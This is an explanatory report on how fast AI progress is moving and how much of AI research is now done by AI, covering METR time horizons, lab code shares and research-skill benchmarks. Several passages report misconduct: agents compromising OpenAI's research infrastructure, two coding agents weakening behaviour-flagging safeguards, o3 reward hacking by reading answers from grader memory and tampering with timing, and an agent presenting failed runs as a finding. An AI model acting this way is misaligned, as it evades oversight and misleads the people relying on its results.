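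Each row depends on two uncertain estimates, so the decimals are not very reliable. OpenAI had finished training both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 before it released ChatGPT, so ChatGPT's success could not have caused the fast first step. The slowest step came right after the launch. The horizon began to double about every three months only after reasoning models appeared.

METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes how correcting a mistake lowered its time horizon estimates for recent models by up to 20 per cent. A 20 per cent cut is about a third of one doubling, which barely affects a three-year trend but matters a good deal for claims about a single new model. METR (2026) also acknowledged that its June 2026 estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it scored the runs.

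### What happened in 2024?

Reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers is the leading explanation for the faster pace. *METR time horizons now 10x/year*, a forum post from early 2026, argues that this speedup is temporary. Developers had used only a small share of their compute for this kind of training, so they could increase the amount quickly. Once that share is large, the amount can grow no faster than total compute, and the post predicted a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. Some developers may already be nearing this limit. Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4 assumes that xAI used between 10% and 100% as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining. In November 2026, Epoch AI was still reporting growth of 14 points a year on the ECI.

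*I'm confused by the change in the METR trend*, another forum discussion, rejects reinforcement learning from human feedback as the cause of the 2024 bend because developers were already using it in 2022. It also finds that reasoning models fit only imperfectly.

The bend may be partly a product of the measurements. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* points out that researchers design benchmarks with current models in mind. A shift in what developers train for, or in what researchers choose to test, could bend both the ECI and the time horizon, in which case neither would independently confirm the other. This is a good reason to be cautious about the size of the acceleration, but a less convincing reason to doubt that there was one, because models could complete much longer tasks in 2026 than in 2024.

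### Claude Mythos Preview as a test

In April 2026, progress seemed to speed up again with Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic measures its models on its own version of the capability index, which includes internal benchmarks, and until then their scores had risen in a straight line. Mythos Preview scored about 8 points higher than Claude Opus 4.6, which was two months older. A gain of that size had previously taken Anthropic about six months.

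The size of the new slope depended almost entirely on where the new line began. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, from Forecasting AI Futures, reports that Anthropic calculated that growth had risen from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year if the break came at Opus 4.5, in November 2025, and from 15.7 to 67.4 if it came at Opus 4.6, in February 2026. The second figure is little more than the slope of a line between two models, and any line that starts just before an unusually good model will be steep.

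The same article converted the jump into a time horizon of 87 hours and calculated what would follow if the horizon then doubled every month, but warned that Mythos Preview was probably an outlier. METR had tested an early version in March and estimated a horizon of at least 16 hours, with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours, according to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*. The extrapolated 87 hours is well above that range, but METR's test could not have confirmed it because the hardest tasks take people only about 30 hours.

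Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, considered four explanations:

- It was a fluke, or Anthropic was catching up after falling behind on the index.
- Anthropic had made an unusually large increase in training compute. Mythos cost about five times as much to use as earlier models, which suggests that it was a much bigger model.
- Models had begun to learn general skills of planning and correcting their own mistakes, which would make ever longer tasks come within reach ever faster.
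- AI was already making Anthropic's researchers so productive that they could progress three times as fast.

Todd found the first two most plausible. Anthropic attributed the gains it could identify to human research, not to help from AI, but kept the details of the advance secret. Outside estimates suggested a smaller jump, putting Mythos Preview at about 161 on Epoch AI's public scale, close to the existing trend. Todd had heard that even this was slightly too high because Anthropic had anchored its scale to the wrong version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

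Later models offer a better test than further analysis of Mythos. They should stay above the old trend line if the acceleration is lasting, but return to near it if Mythos was a fluke or the result of a single large training run. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 scored on the old line, but it came out nine days after the Mythos announcement, too soon to have benefited from Mythos. Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, is a better test. It scored 162.5 on the ECI, close to the 162.0 predicted by Epoch AI's trend line. From the best public model's score of 156.2 in February, growth of 28.8 points a year would have taken the frontier to about 166 by June, and growth of 67.4 points a year would have taken it to about 179. Anthropic's scale does not match Epoch AI's exactly, but the gap is too wide for the mismatch to matter.

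Mythos Preview therefore did not mark a new trend for the frontier as a whole. But according to the website Globaia, METR estimated in November 2026 that the pace of progress at Anthropic had about doubled. That estimate is close to the lower of Anthropic's two spring figures, and METR based it on much more than one model's score.

### Was ChatGPT the cause?

ChatGPT could have sped up progress by bringing in money, chips and people, and the money and chips certainly arrived. The timing of the 2024 acceleration is compatible with this, because companies need time to order chips, install them and train new models on them. Epoch AI finds that a one-gigawatt data centre takes about two years to build. More chips would also have allowed more experiments and more reinforcement learning, which don't necessarily increase the size of the largest training run.

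One argument against ChatGPT having caused a speedup is that much of the work was already under way. By 2020, training compute was growing as fast as it did after ChatGPT's release. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, three months before ChatGPT came out, and Google and Anthropic already had working chatbots. The response to ChatGPT may even have slowed some research, because Google moved people from research teams to products.

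AI safety researchers were arguing about this within two months of the launch, and some felt partly responsible. Paul Christiano had helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback at OpenAI, and critics said that a technique meant to make models safer had instead made them profitable, and so brought dangerous AI closer. Christiano defended the work in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* in January 2023. He argued that the technique did not yet matter much to companies' income, because training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well, and that others would have developed it anyway as it became more valuable. He also thought that holding it back would have led everyone to underestimate AI for longer, and that progress would then have come later but more abruptly.

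Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, the forum where the exchange took place, found this hard to reconcile with ChatGPT's sudden popularity. He thought training from human feedback was almost the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3. Christiano replied that the conversational format and easy access mattered much more, and that a chatbot trained only on good sample dialogues would have had a very similar effect.

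The history of OpenAI's products supports Christiano on this narrower point. OpenAI had offered InstructGPT, an earlier model trained with the same method, to developers from January 2022, and no boom followed. But if the free chat window caused the boom, then OpenAI's decision to release one mattered a great deal, so Christiano's reply is a stronger defence of the training method than of the launch.

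How much the launch mattered depends on what would have happened without it. Roose reported that OpenAI had planned to release GPT-4 in early 2023 with a few chatbots, before it decided in November 2022 to release an older model first. If the boom would otherwise have started with GPT-4's release on 14 March 2023, ChatGPT brought it forward by three and a half months. At the ECI's recent rate of 14 points a year, that is about 4 points of progress, slightly more than the difference between GPT-5.4 Pro and GPT-5.5 Pro. The effect would be larger if a paid and more cautious release had failed to catch the public's attention, or if Google had then held back its own chatbot for years.

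Nobody can check which of these histories is right. ChatGPT affected every leading developer at once, in China as well as the United States, so there are no unaffected companies to compare them with. The H100 and GPT-4 arrived within months of it and would have attracted buyers and investors without it. The claim is also hard to refute because spending takes a long time to produce results, so almost any later acceleration could be the delayed effect of money that arrived in 2023. The technology that OpenAI and its competitors already had is good evidence for a shift of some months. A shift of several years is hard to believe, because all of these companies would have had to leave finished technology unused for most of that time when they were already worried about being overtaken.

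## Which parts of building a new model does AI do now?

By late 2026, AI wrote most of the code at the leading developers and did much of the work of keeping experiments running. People still chose the research goals and had the last word on which results to believe. In September that year, OpenAI published a breakdown of the work that its researchers give to coding agents, which are models that write and run code over many steps. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) uses a taxonomy by Epoch AI, inspired by O*NET, a long-standing system for classifying jobs. The taxonomy has six phases:

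- Decide: what to work on, what to continue and where to put resources
- Design: research ideas and engineering specifications
- Build: code and datasets
- Run: training and evaluation runs, hardware, and serving models to users
- Analyse: experiments, models, deployments and outside research
- Communicate: findings, feedback, status and decisions

OpenAI sorted its agents' output into these phases and measured it in tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. Every category grew between January and August 2026. Research and infrastructure code was the largest in January, and technical help and the monitoring of runs rose notably. High-level planning remained a minimal share of the output. Token counts probably understate planning, because cancelling a project takes one sentence while building an evaluation takes thousands of lines. But OpenAI's description of who does what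 is consistent with the low figure.

### Decide and design

People at OpenAI still set the research priorities, judge which ideas to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system. On 20 July 2026, for example, OpenAI temporarily shut down a service it used for training after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. On 7 August, it imposed further restrictions because of early evidence that its Astra model might have critical hacking abilities. Over the following week, the number of chips allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59 per cent in the training jobs that OpenAI analysed. Researchers moved about 85 per cent of that capacity to other models.

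AI takes part in smaller decisions, such as what to try next when an investigation has stalled. Anthropic has tested Claude on such decisions, but a person had chosen what to investigate.

Agents can do much more of the design work when someone has defined success in advance. In April 2026 Anthropic gave a group of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, roughly whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules. The agents proposed hypotheses, designed and ran all the experiments, shared their findings with one another and tried again. They worked for a combined 800 hours and used about $18,000 of compute. Their result did not carry over cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells. Much design work also lacks a score that an agent can check its ideas against.

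AI appears to have begun contributing ideas to frontier models too. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), OpenAI interviewed its researchers for a second report in November. They credited people with the ideas OpenAI asked about in GPT-6 Astra, but said that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped to generate key insights about pretraining for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. "Helped to generate" could mean anything from proposing an idea to running the experiment that revealed it. The interviewees also criticised the agents' research judgment, though one had "no confidence" that people would remain better than AI at coming up with ideas.

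### Build

Coding has changed the most. As of May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code that Anthropic merged into its main codebase. The share was in the low single digits before Anthropic released a preview of its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025. Anthropic's leaders have given a figure of 90 per cent or more, which includes scripts and experimental code that never reach the main codebase.

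The number of lines of code each Anthropic engineer merged per day was flat from 2021 to 2024. It began to rise in 2025, when Claude became able to run code as well as suggest it, and rose faster in 2026 as Claude worked alone for longer. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic thinks this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

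AI also writes most of Google DeepMind's production code, but people remain closely involved. Decrypt reported in October 2026 that about 88 per cent of the company's code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, while the other 12 per cent or so had little human involvement. A heading in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes some components of AI R&D as "getting automated" while people stay involved.

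Some of the new code is work that nobody would have done by hand. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes at Anthropic that cut one class of errors a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. Anthropic would hardly have assigned an engineer to it for that long, so the fixes shouldn't be counted as four years saved.

Engineers now spend more of their time describing what they want and reviewing what AI produces. Many engineers at Anthropic, though not all, thought in mid-2026 that Claude's code had become about as good as their own. Claude also reviews code. Anthropic estimated from its records that an automated review of every change would have caught about a third of the bugs that human engineers missed and that led to past incidents on its chatbot's website.

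Agents still struggle with some kinds of code. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives OpenAI's estimates for August to mid-October. Agents succeeded without human intervention on 79 per cent of tasks that involved watching training runs for problems, but on only 25 per cent of tasks that involved writing code to run finished models and serve them to users. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports the second figure as a 75 per cent failure rate. That overstates the failures, because the 75 per cent also counts any task that an agent finished after a researcher corrected it.

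### Run and analyse

By early 2026, developers were using AI models to help run the models' own training. In February OpenAI called GPT-5.3-Codex its first model that was "instrumental in creating itself". OpenAI's researchers used early versions to monitor and debug the model's training run, and its engineers used them to trace bugs and adjust the number of chips as user traffic rose and fell. People still ran the development process as a whole. The early versions helped finish the same model, which is a shorter loop than one in which each generation helps build the next.

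At Anthropic, a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude some text about the incident and access to the computing cluster. Claude worked through the running jobs, tested one setting at a time, and traced the crashes to an obscure debugging option. It then reproduced the crash and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, and Anthropic estimates it would normally have taken two to three days.

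An agent can check its fix for a crashed job by restarting the job and seeing whether it crashes again. That probably helps explain why agents are so useful for troubleshooting. Several OpenAI teams held office hours for researchers whose experiments had failed. Attendance fell in 2026, and one team ended its sessions and spent the time improving other systems.

GPT-5.3-Codex helped analyze results during its own testing. An OpenAI researcher asked how much more work the model got done in each turn of a conversation. The model devised simple text searches to estimate how often users had to clarify a request or reacted badly to an answer, ran them over all the session logs, and wrote a report. The researcher still had to decide whether the searches measured the right thing.

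Developers also use AI to measure how well their AI works. OpenAI's success rates come from an automated classifier that reads agents' sessions, and Anthropic uses a Claude model to judge whether Claude Code did what the user wanted. Developers can grade far more sessions this way than people could read, but a classifier that too readily accepts agents' claims of success will inflate the scores of persuasive agents.

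Agents with access to research systems also need a kind of supervision that older software did not. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI reported in October that two internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour.

### Communicate

There is less published evidence about communication than about code. Agents write up their results, as GPT-5.3-Codex did with the session logs, and answer questions that researchers used to ask colleagues. OpenAI found that requests for help had declined in one of its main internal support channels, and as far as it knew, the questions had not moved to another channel staffed by people.

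Asking an agent is quicker than asking a colleague, but it removes conversations that helped staff keep track of each other's work. One Anthropic employee called each small favour now asked of Claude instead of a colleague "a lost bid for human collaboration". Another said that on days when everything breaks, they realise they no longer know what they have been doing. Someone in that position can hardly report their findings well or judge an agent's report of them.

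### How much of the work does AI lead?

Anthropic has tried to measure how much of its AI R&D Claude leads overall. The Rundown AI reports that the share was 26 per cent in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies publish this figure and two others, on how well people oversee agents and how developers allocate compute.

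Here, "leading" a task means completing most of it from a broad prompt, under human supervision. In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude diagnosed a broken data pipeline, repaired and tested it, and then asked an engineer whether to deploy the fix. The index weights each task by how long it would take a person, so a ten-hour task counts ten times as much as a one-hour task. It also relies partly on Claude's own ratings. A person starts and supervises each task, so the figure does not mean that 26 per cent of Anthropic's research happens without people.

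OpenAI measured 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour in its research organisation in mid-August. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* converts this into 24.8 hours of agent runtime for each eight-hour human day. Several agents can run at once, and the total includes subagents, which other agents start to do part of a job. Until June, the agents' combined runtime was lower than the human total. By October, the average was 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher, and more than two thirds of researchers had at least four agents running at once at their daily peak.

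An agent-workday is an amount of running time, so it need not contain a day's worth of useful work. OpenAI's estimates of success are more informative:

| Time the task would take a person | Success without human help, March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Better models may not explain the whole rise, because researchers may also have learned which tasks to hand over. OpenAI said in September that it had reached its goal of building an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In the six months before the September report, people intervened at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that succeeded.

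### Training data, feedback and distillation

Models helped shape their successors long before they could run experiments, for example by producing or selecting training data. Meta used Llama 2 to label examples of good and bad text, then used those labels to train the filters that selected data for Llama 3, released in 2024. Meta also had the largest Llama 3 model write programming problems and solutions, a form of synthetic data. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that training this model on its own output did not help and could make it worse.

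To fix this, they ran the code, kept the solutions that passed automated tests, and showed the model its errors when a solution failed so that it could try again. About a fifth of the solutions were wrong at first and correct after this step. Tests add information about which answers are right, which a model can't get by simply repeating its own answers. Without such a check, errors can accumulate. Shumailov and colleagues showed in Nature in 2024 that when each generation of a model learns from the unfiltered output of the one before, the models gradually lose the ability to produce rare kinds of text.

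Models also give feedback used in training. Anthropic described Constitutional AI in December 2022, two weeks after ChatGPT's release. In this method, a model answers a harmful request, criticises its answer using a written principle, and rewrites it. Developers train the model on the rewritten answers. Next, a model compares pairs of answers and picks the one that better fits the principles. Developers use these choices to train a reward model, as OpenAI had done with human rankings for ChatGPT. People write the principles, and AI makes the thousands of judgments that apply them. Developers can also use models to grade reinforcement learning tasks when no simple program can check the answer.

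In distillation, a strong "teacher" model produces answers and a smaller "student" model learns to imitate them. DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples prepared with its R1 model to train smaller models that others had released, and passed on much of R1's skill at reasoning. The student is usually weaker than its teacher, so distillation mostly makes existing abilities cheaper to use. It can still speed up research, since a cheaper model can grade more answers or run more experiments on the same budget.

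These techniques barely show up in statistics about code. A short script can have a model produce a million training examples, which may affect the next model far more than the script's length suggests.

### AI that improves chips and research software

Google has used AI to help design the chips it trains its models on. In a 2021 Nature paper, its researchers described a reinforcement-learning system that arranges the components of a chip, and Google later used it for several generations of its AI processors. Other chip designers have disputed whether it beats good commercial software.

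AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, is a clearer case of a model helping to train its own family of models. A person supplies a program and an automatic way to score it. Gemini models propose changes to the program, AlphaEvolve runs and scores each version, and the best versions become starting points for further changes. This can continue for many rounds without anyone reading the code.

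Google DeepMind used AlphaEvolve to speed up a kernel, a small program that carries out one operation on a chip, in this case multiplying large grids of numbers. AlphaEvolve found a way to divide up the multiplication that made the kernel 23 per cent faster, which cut Gemini's total training time by 1 per cent. A 23 per cent increase in speed cuts the kernel's running time by about 19 per cent, so the kernel must have accounted for roughly 5 per cent of training time. AlphaEvolve also improved the scheduling of jobs in Google's data centres, which recovered an average of 0.7 per cent of the company's worldwide computing resources, and it simplified a circuit for a future AI chip.

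Savings of around 1 per cent are worth a lot of money at Google's scale, but it would take many of them to change the pace of progress. The method also needs a score that a computer can calculate quickly. A kernel's speed is easy to measure, but the value of a new research direction may not be clear for months.

AIDE², from the start-up Weco, uses one AI agent to rewrite another that does research. A research agent consists of a language model and a surrounding program, often called a scaffold, that determines what the model sees, which tools it can use, and which of its earlier attempts it returns to. Rewriting the scaffold can make the agent search more efficiently, but it doesn't retrain the language model, so the agent gets better at using abilities the model already has. Someone also has to choose the tasks and the score that define a better agent. AIDE² is an example of AI improving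 an AI researcher, but a much narrower one than a model that designs and trains its successor.

### Why code and tokens do not measure progress

The figures for code and agent use have grown quickly, but they mainly measure activity rather than research. OpenAI valued the median researcher's agent use at more than $600 a day in mid-August and $2,400 a day in October. At the 90th percentile, the value rose from more than $7,000 to $23,000. These values are based on list prices rather than what OpenAI paid, and they go up when researchers switch to a more expensive model. Average agent runtime less than doubled over the same two months.

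OpenAI's number of experiments has grown much less than its use of agents. The company reported in September that experiments per active experimenter had reached a record, but noted that its supply of compute had also grown considerably. In *Grendel1209's Shortform*, the forum user Grendel1209 (2026) estimated from charts in the November follow-up, also titled *Research acceleration* (2026), that agent use had risen by about 900 per cent since July. By the same estimate, lines of code per contributor had risen about eightfold, while experiments per researcher had almost levelled off. If that reading is right, a shortage of compute could explain the levelling off, or researchers may be running fewer but better experiments. More experiments would not prove faster progress, since researchers can learn more from one good experiment than from ten careless ones.

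Since some of the extra code is worth little, output can rise far more than productivity. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, guessed in a post that even if AI wrote 90 per cent of the code, engineers might become less than twice as productive. Output has also risen outside AI companies, probably by much more than productivity. Developers recorded about a billion changes on GitHub, the largest website for sharing code, in 2025. By mid-2026 they were recording 275 million a week, about 14 times the 2025 average.

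Individual success stories describe useful work in detail, but companies choose which ones to tell. METR (2026) points out that reports of AI's contributions to research favour successes, and that it is hard to judge how large those contributions are relative to the human effort involved.

The share of code written by AI is a poor indicator of progress. AI writes most of the code at both Google and Anthropic, but Google found no significant end-to-end acceleration of its AI R&D in October 2026, while METR concluded in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that AI assistance had probably caused most of a recent speed-up at Anthropic.

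## How well does AI do AI research when it is tested?

Models now beat skilled people at research tasks that have a fixed goal and an automatic score. They do much worse when they have to decide what would answer a question or which of their results matter. Unlike figures on code and agent use, controlled tests can show this difference because they compare models with people on the same work. Developers have already replaced several of the tested models, so it matters which version each result comes from.

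### Tasks that a program can score

Each time Anthropic releases a model, it gives the model code that trains a small AI model and tells it to make that code run as fast as possible. The new code must pass the same correctness checks as the old. The model rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make the code 4 times faster.

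Mythos Preview is clearly better at speeding up this code than a person given a day. But the comparison doesn't show what an expert could do in a month, and a 52-fold speedup is only possible if the starting code is very slow. Real training code is much more efficient. AlphaEvolve's faster kernel, for example, cut Gemini's training time by only 1 per cent.

METR's RE-Bench, from November 2024, compared models with people more carefully. It consists of seven machine-learning engineering problems, which 61 experts worked on for eight hours at a time. The best agents, built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1-preview, scored four times as high as the experts when both had two hours. At eight hours the experts were slightly ahead, and with 32 hours, spread over several attempts, they scored twice as high as the best agent. The agents tried solutions far faster than people, but gained less from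 extra time.

Those agents are now two years old, and similar tests have multiplied. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists several. In PostTrainBench, agents have a fixed time to improve small language models after pretraining. In MLS-Bench, they try to devise better machine-learning methods and compete with expert solutions. Agents have also beaten a human baseline at training a small GPT-2-style model quickly. A program scores the results in each of these tests.

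Models quickly approach the maximum score on such tests. CORE-Bench measures whether a model can reproduce a published study from its code and data. Models succeeded about 20 per cent of the time in 2024 and had nearly perfect scores fifteen months later. On SWE-bench, which consists of real software bugs, scores rose from the low single digits to near the maximum in two years. Near-perfect scores on these tests are also weak evidence of how well models do research that the tests don't cover.

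Models can also raise a score without doing the work, which researchers call reward hacking. METR reported in June 2025 that OpenAI's o3 had cheated in about 30 per cent of its RE-Bench runs. In one run, o3 was supposed to write a faster program. Instead, it wrote code that found the correct answer in the grader's memory, returned it, and interfered with the timing. Reward hacking is a particular danger in tests of speed, where people may see an impressive number and check nothing else.

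Developers also mean more by automating research than doing well on scored tasks. Google has set two thresholds for its models' abilities, one for automating AI R&D and one for accelerating it. The forecasting company FutureSearch notes that the October 2026 model card for Gemini 4 Argon lists both as not reached.

### Choosing the next experiment

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tests skill at choosing experiments separately from skill at coding, because an agent that codes quickly can get good results from poorly chosen experiments by running more of them. It uses eight new AI research problems, on subjects such as selecting pretraining data and predicting human preferences, which were kept secret so that models could not have seen the answers. A model or a human expert acts as the researcher and describes an experiment in words. Another model, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code,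 runs the experiment and reports back. The researcher then chooses the next experiment. The run ends after the experiments have used 40 hours on an H100 chip or after 120 hours in total, whichever comes first.

Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts who had done research on closely related problems, some of them at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. At least two worked on each problem, without AI help in designing experiments or interpreting the results, and the best attempt became the expert standard. The main measure is a ratio of chip time:

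compute multiplier = hours the expert needs to reach a score / hours the model needs to reach the same score.

If the expert takes 40 hours to reach a score and the model takes 20, the multiplier is two. If the model never catches up, the comparison uses the model's final score and the time the expert took to pass it.

| Model in the researcher's role | Compute multiplier | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
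| o1 | 0.07 | 0.03–0.14 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.84 | 0.45–1.78 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (seven problems) | 1.68 | 0.76–3.81 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (seven problems) | 2.25 | 1.16–4.29 |

Opus 5.5 scored 2.30 on the full scale, which adjusts for the problem it refused to work on, and was the only model in the table that clearly beat the experts. The experts were scored on the best of two or more attempts and each model on its average over six runs, which made the comparison harder for the models. A run by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert's.

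Since December 2025 the compute multiplier of the best models has doubled about every three months, compared with every 14 months before. But the quality of their final results, relative to the experts', has doubled every 14.6 months throughout, with no significant change of pace. The two rates can differ because progress on a problem usually slows as work continues. Suppose an expert reaches 95 per cent of her final score after 20 hours and spends another 20 on the rest. A model that ends at 95 per cent of her score gets a multiplier of 0.5 and one that matches her gets 1, so a small improvement in the result doubles the multiplier. The three-month figure is therefore a poor guide to how fast the quality of the research is improving.

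TasteVal also gives the researcher unusually helpful feedback, in the form of a score on a validation set that closely resembles the hidden test data. Scoring typically takes less than ten minutes. Jaffe and Sherburn removed this feedback from four problems, so the model had to work out for itself what would count as progress. Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057, but with only four problems, neither drop was statistically significant. No expert attempted the harder versions, so human performance might have dropped as much.

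The models had habits that a supervisor would try to correct. The strongest experts first repeated the same experiment to see how much the score varied by chance, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that variation. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment. It also bundled several training runs into one experiment, so it seldom gave up on an idea halfway.

To look for original ideas, Jaffe and Sherburn had another model, Fable 5.0, search the literature and classify 540 of the models' solutions. Most of the better ones combined known methods or, less often, altered one. None contained a component new to the literature, but neither did any of the experts' solutions, and only 8 per cent of those altered a known method. Forty hours on one chip may leave anyone little room for invention, so the result is better evidence of the kind of progress TasteVal rewards than of who is more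 original.

Cheating probably had little effect on these scores. Jaffe and Sherburn hid the test score from the researchers, had a model inspect every run, and checked by hand whatever it flagged. They found no cheating in the final submissions of Opus 5.5, Fable 5.1 or GPT-6 Astra. Elsewhere in the runs, the most common violation was training on the validation set.

Anthropic has tested Claude models on a smaller decision, what to try next when an investigation has gone wrong. It searched records of Claude Code sessions from January to March 2026 and found 129 moments when one of its researchers took an unproductive detour. It gave various Claude models the work up to that moment and had them suggest a next step. Another Claude model, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether the model's suggestion or the researcher's choice was better. Claude Opus 4.5, from November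 2025, won 51 per cent of these comparisons, and Mythos Preview won 64 per cent in April 2026.

The increase is more informative than the scores themselves. Anthropic chose moments when the person was known to have gone wrong, so almost any different suggestion had an advantage, and it acknowledges that the comparison isn't like-for-like. Nobody tried the models' suggestions to see whether they worked. Sampling error alone is about eight percentage points either way for each figure. Still, the later model did better on the same moments, which suggests some real improvement in judgment.

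Models do less well when they judge whole proposals. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had experienced researchers compare pairs of proposals for AI safety research, discuss their disagreements and revise their scores. They kept 92 pairs on which the researchers had strong preferences. Claude Fable 5 agreed with those preferences 60 per cent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 per cent for an expert and 50 per cent for guessing. With little time to reason, it did no better than chance.

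*IdeaTaste* (2026) compares more than 90,000 proposals by AI agents with the directions that human research communities took. The agents fell well short of the human level, and generating up to 17 times as many proposals did not close the gap. They often found the right general area but had trouble turning it into the concrete approaches that people went on to pursue. A good idea that no human researcher had earns no credit in this kind of test, so the test measures how closely AI follows human taste, which may not be the best taste. The same objection applies to TASTE, but less so to TasteVal, where experiments are judged by whether they raise the score.

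### Whole research projects

The most impressive result on a complete project comes from Anthropic's April 2026 experiment, in which a team of Claude agents looked for ways to let a weak model supervise a stronger one. The weak model labels training examples and makes mistakes, and the strong model learns from those labels. The lowest expected result, or floor, is the weak model's own performance. The ceiling is what the strong model achieves when it learns from correct answers. Researchers measure how much of the distance between them a method recovers:

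gap recovered = (result − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

For example, if the floor is 60 points and the ceiling is 80, a score of 70 recovers half the gap. Two human researchers recovered about 23 per cent of the gap in about a week, and the agents recovered 97 per cent.

The agents worked a combined 800 hours, about ten times what two people work in an ordinary week, so the comparison doesn't show that an agent is better hour for hour. It does show that a team of agents can reach a far better score than two researchers did in a week, on a problem that people have chosen and know how to score. Agents that try many ideas against one score may find methods that suit the particular models and data in the test, which could explain why the agents' method did not carry over cleanly to Anthropic's production models. A human researcher could also choose a method that was too specialised, but would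 be less likely to try hundreds of variations before finding out.

Kirgis and colleagues used a test with no score. They took the central questions of two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet made public. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how well people can control them. The other was how to detect when data in tables has changed so much that a model trained on earlier data becomes unreliable. An agent built on Claude Opus 4.8 had to write a paper on each question that was good enough for the conference. For each paper, it had six days, $3,000 to spend on using the model, and separate credit for running experiments. The original authors then reviewed the agent's papers.

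The agents handled the engineering well. They read the literature, repaired crashing machines, ran hundreds of experiments and typeset their papers. Before the test, 9 of the 11 collaborators who answered a question about this expected the agents to get stuck on errors they could not fix. People patched a bug in the surrounding software, extended the deadline by a day and asked for clearer writing, but did not help with the experiments.

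The papers were poor. Reviewers gave the one on personas 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6, both outright rejections. Each agent started with sensible hypotheses, similar to the authors' own first ideas, but abandoned them after small experiments on data it had selected or invented. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other found that a few possible signals of changing data didn't work and concluded that no such signal existed, which reviewer Viet Nguyen called "a huge leap".

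The agents also received good advice and made poor use of it. AI reviewers pointed out many of the flaws that the human reviewers later raised, but mixed them with minor complaints. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. They gave too much weight to the most lenient reviewing tool, which had recommended accepting early drafts. *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment* (Buntz, 2026) reports that neither agent spent even half of its $3,000, although both knew how much was left. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, that agent used up its budget in just over two days, but otherwise failed in nearly all the same ways.

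Two questions are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that AI had written the papers, and they had spent months on questions that the agents had six days to answer. Buntz adds that members of the core team had publicly argued that recursive self-improvement was not imminent. But bias is unlikely to explain the rejections. Both papers exceeded the conference's page limit, which would have disqualified them before review, and the agents' own review never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds of revision. The team found no significant reward hacking. The agents gave up attractive claims when the evidence went against them, and did so too quickly.

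In 2025, one of three papers written by a system called AI Scientist-v2 scored above the acceptance threshold at a conference workshop, where reviewers did not know which papers were AI-written. But a developer can submit many papers and publicise only the one that gets in. Reviewers also often disagree. When NeurIPS had two committees assess the same papers, the results implied that about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected in a second round. For this reason, Kirgis and colleagues had the original authors, who knew the research question well, judge whether an agent had made progress on it.

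Epoch AI has tested models on its own daily work, some of which is research about AI. In October 2026 it gave six models 11 tasks, including designing research projects, writing short reports and studying data centres. Each model had about the same background information as a new employee, one attempt per task and no human help (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Staff graded the results as they would grade a colleague's work. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, each meeting 65 per cent of the requirements on average. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) say in *We tried to automate Epoch* that they would have rejected or sent back the work on every task.

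Hong and colleagues found that the models did best on clearly defined work such as coding and data analysis. The models could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into workable experiments. GPT-6 Astra made one particularly serious mistake in a pilot experiment on other models. It limited the length of their output so tightly that 22 per cent of the runs could not return an answer, then presented those failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. A person would have to catch this before anyone relied on the report, and checking can take much of the time that the agent saved.

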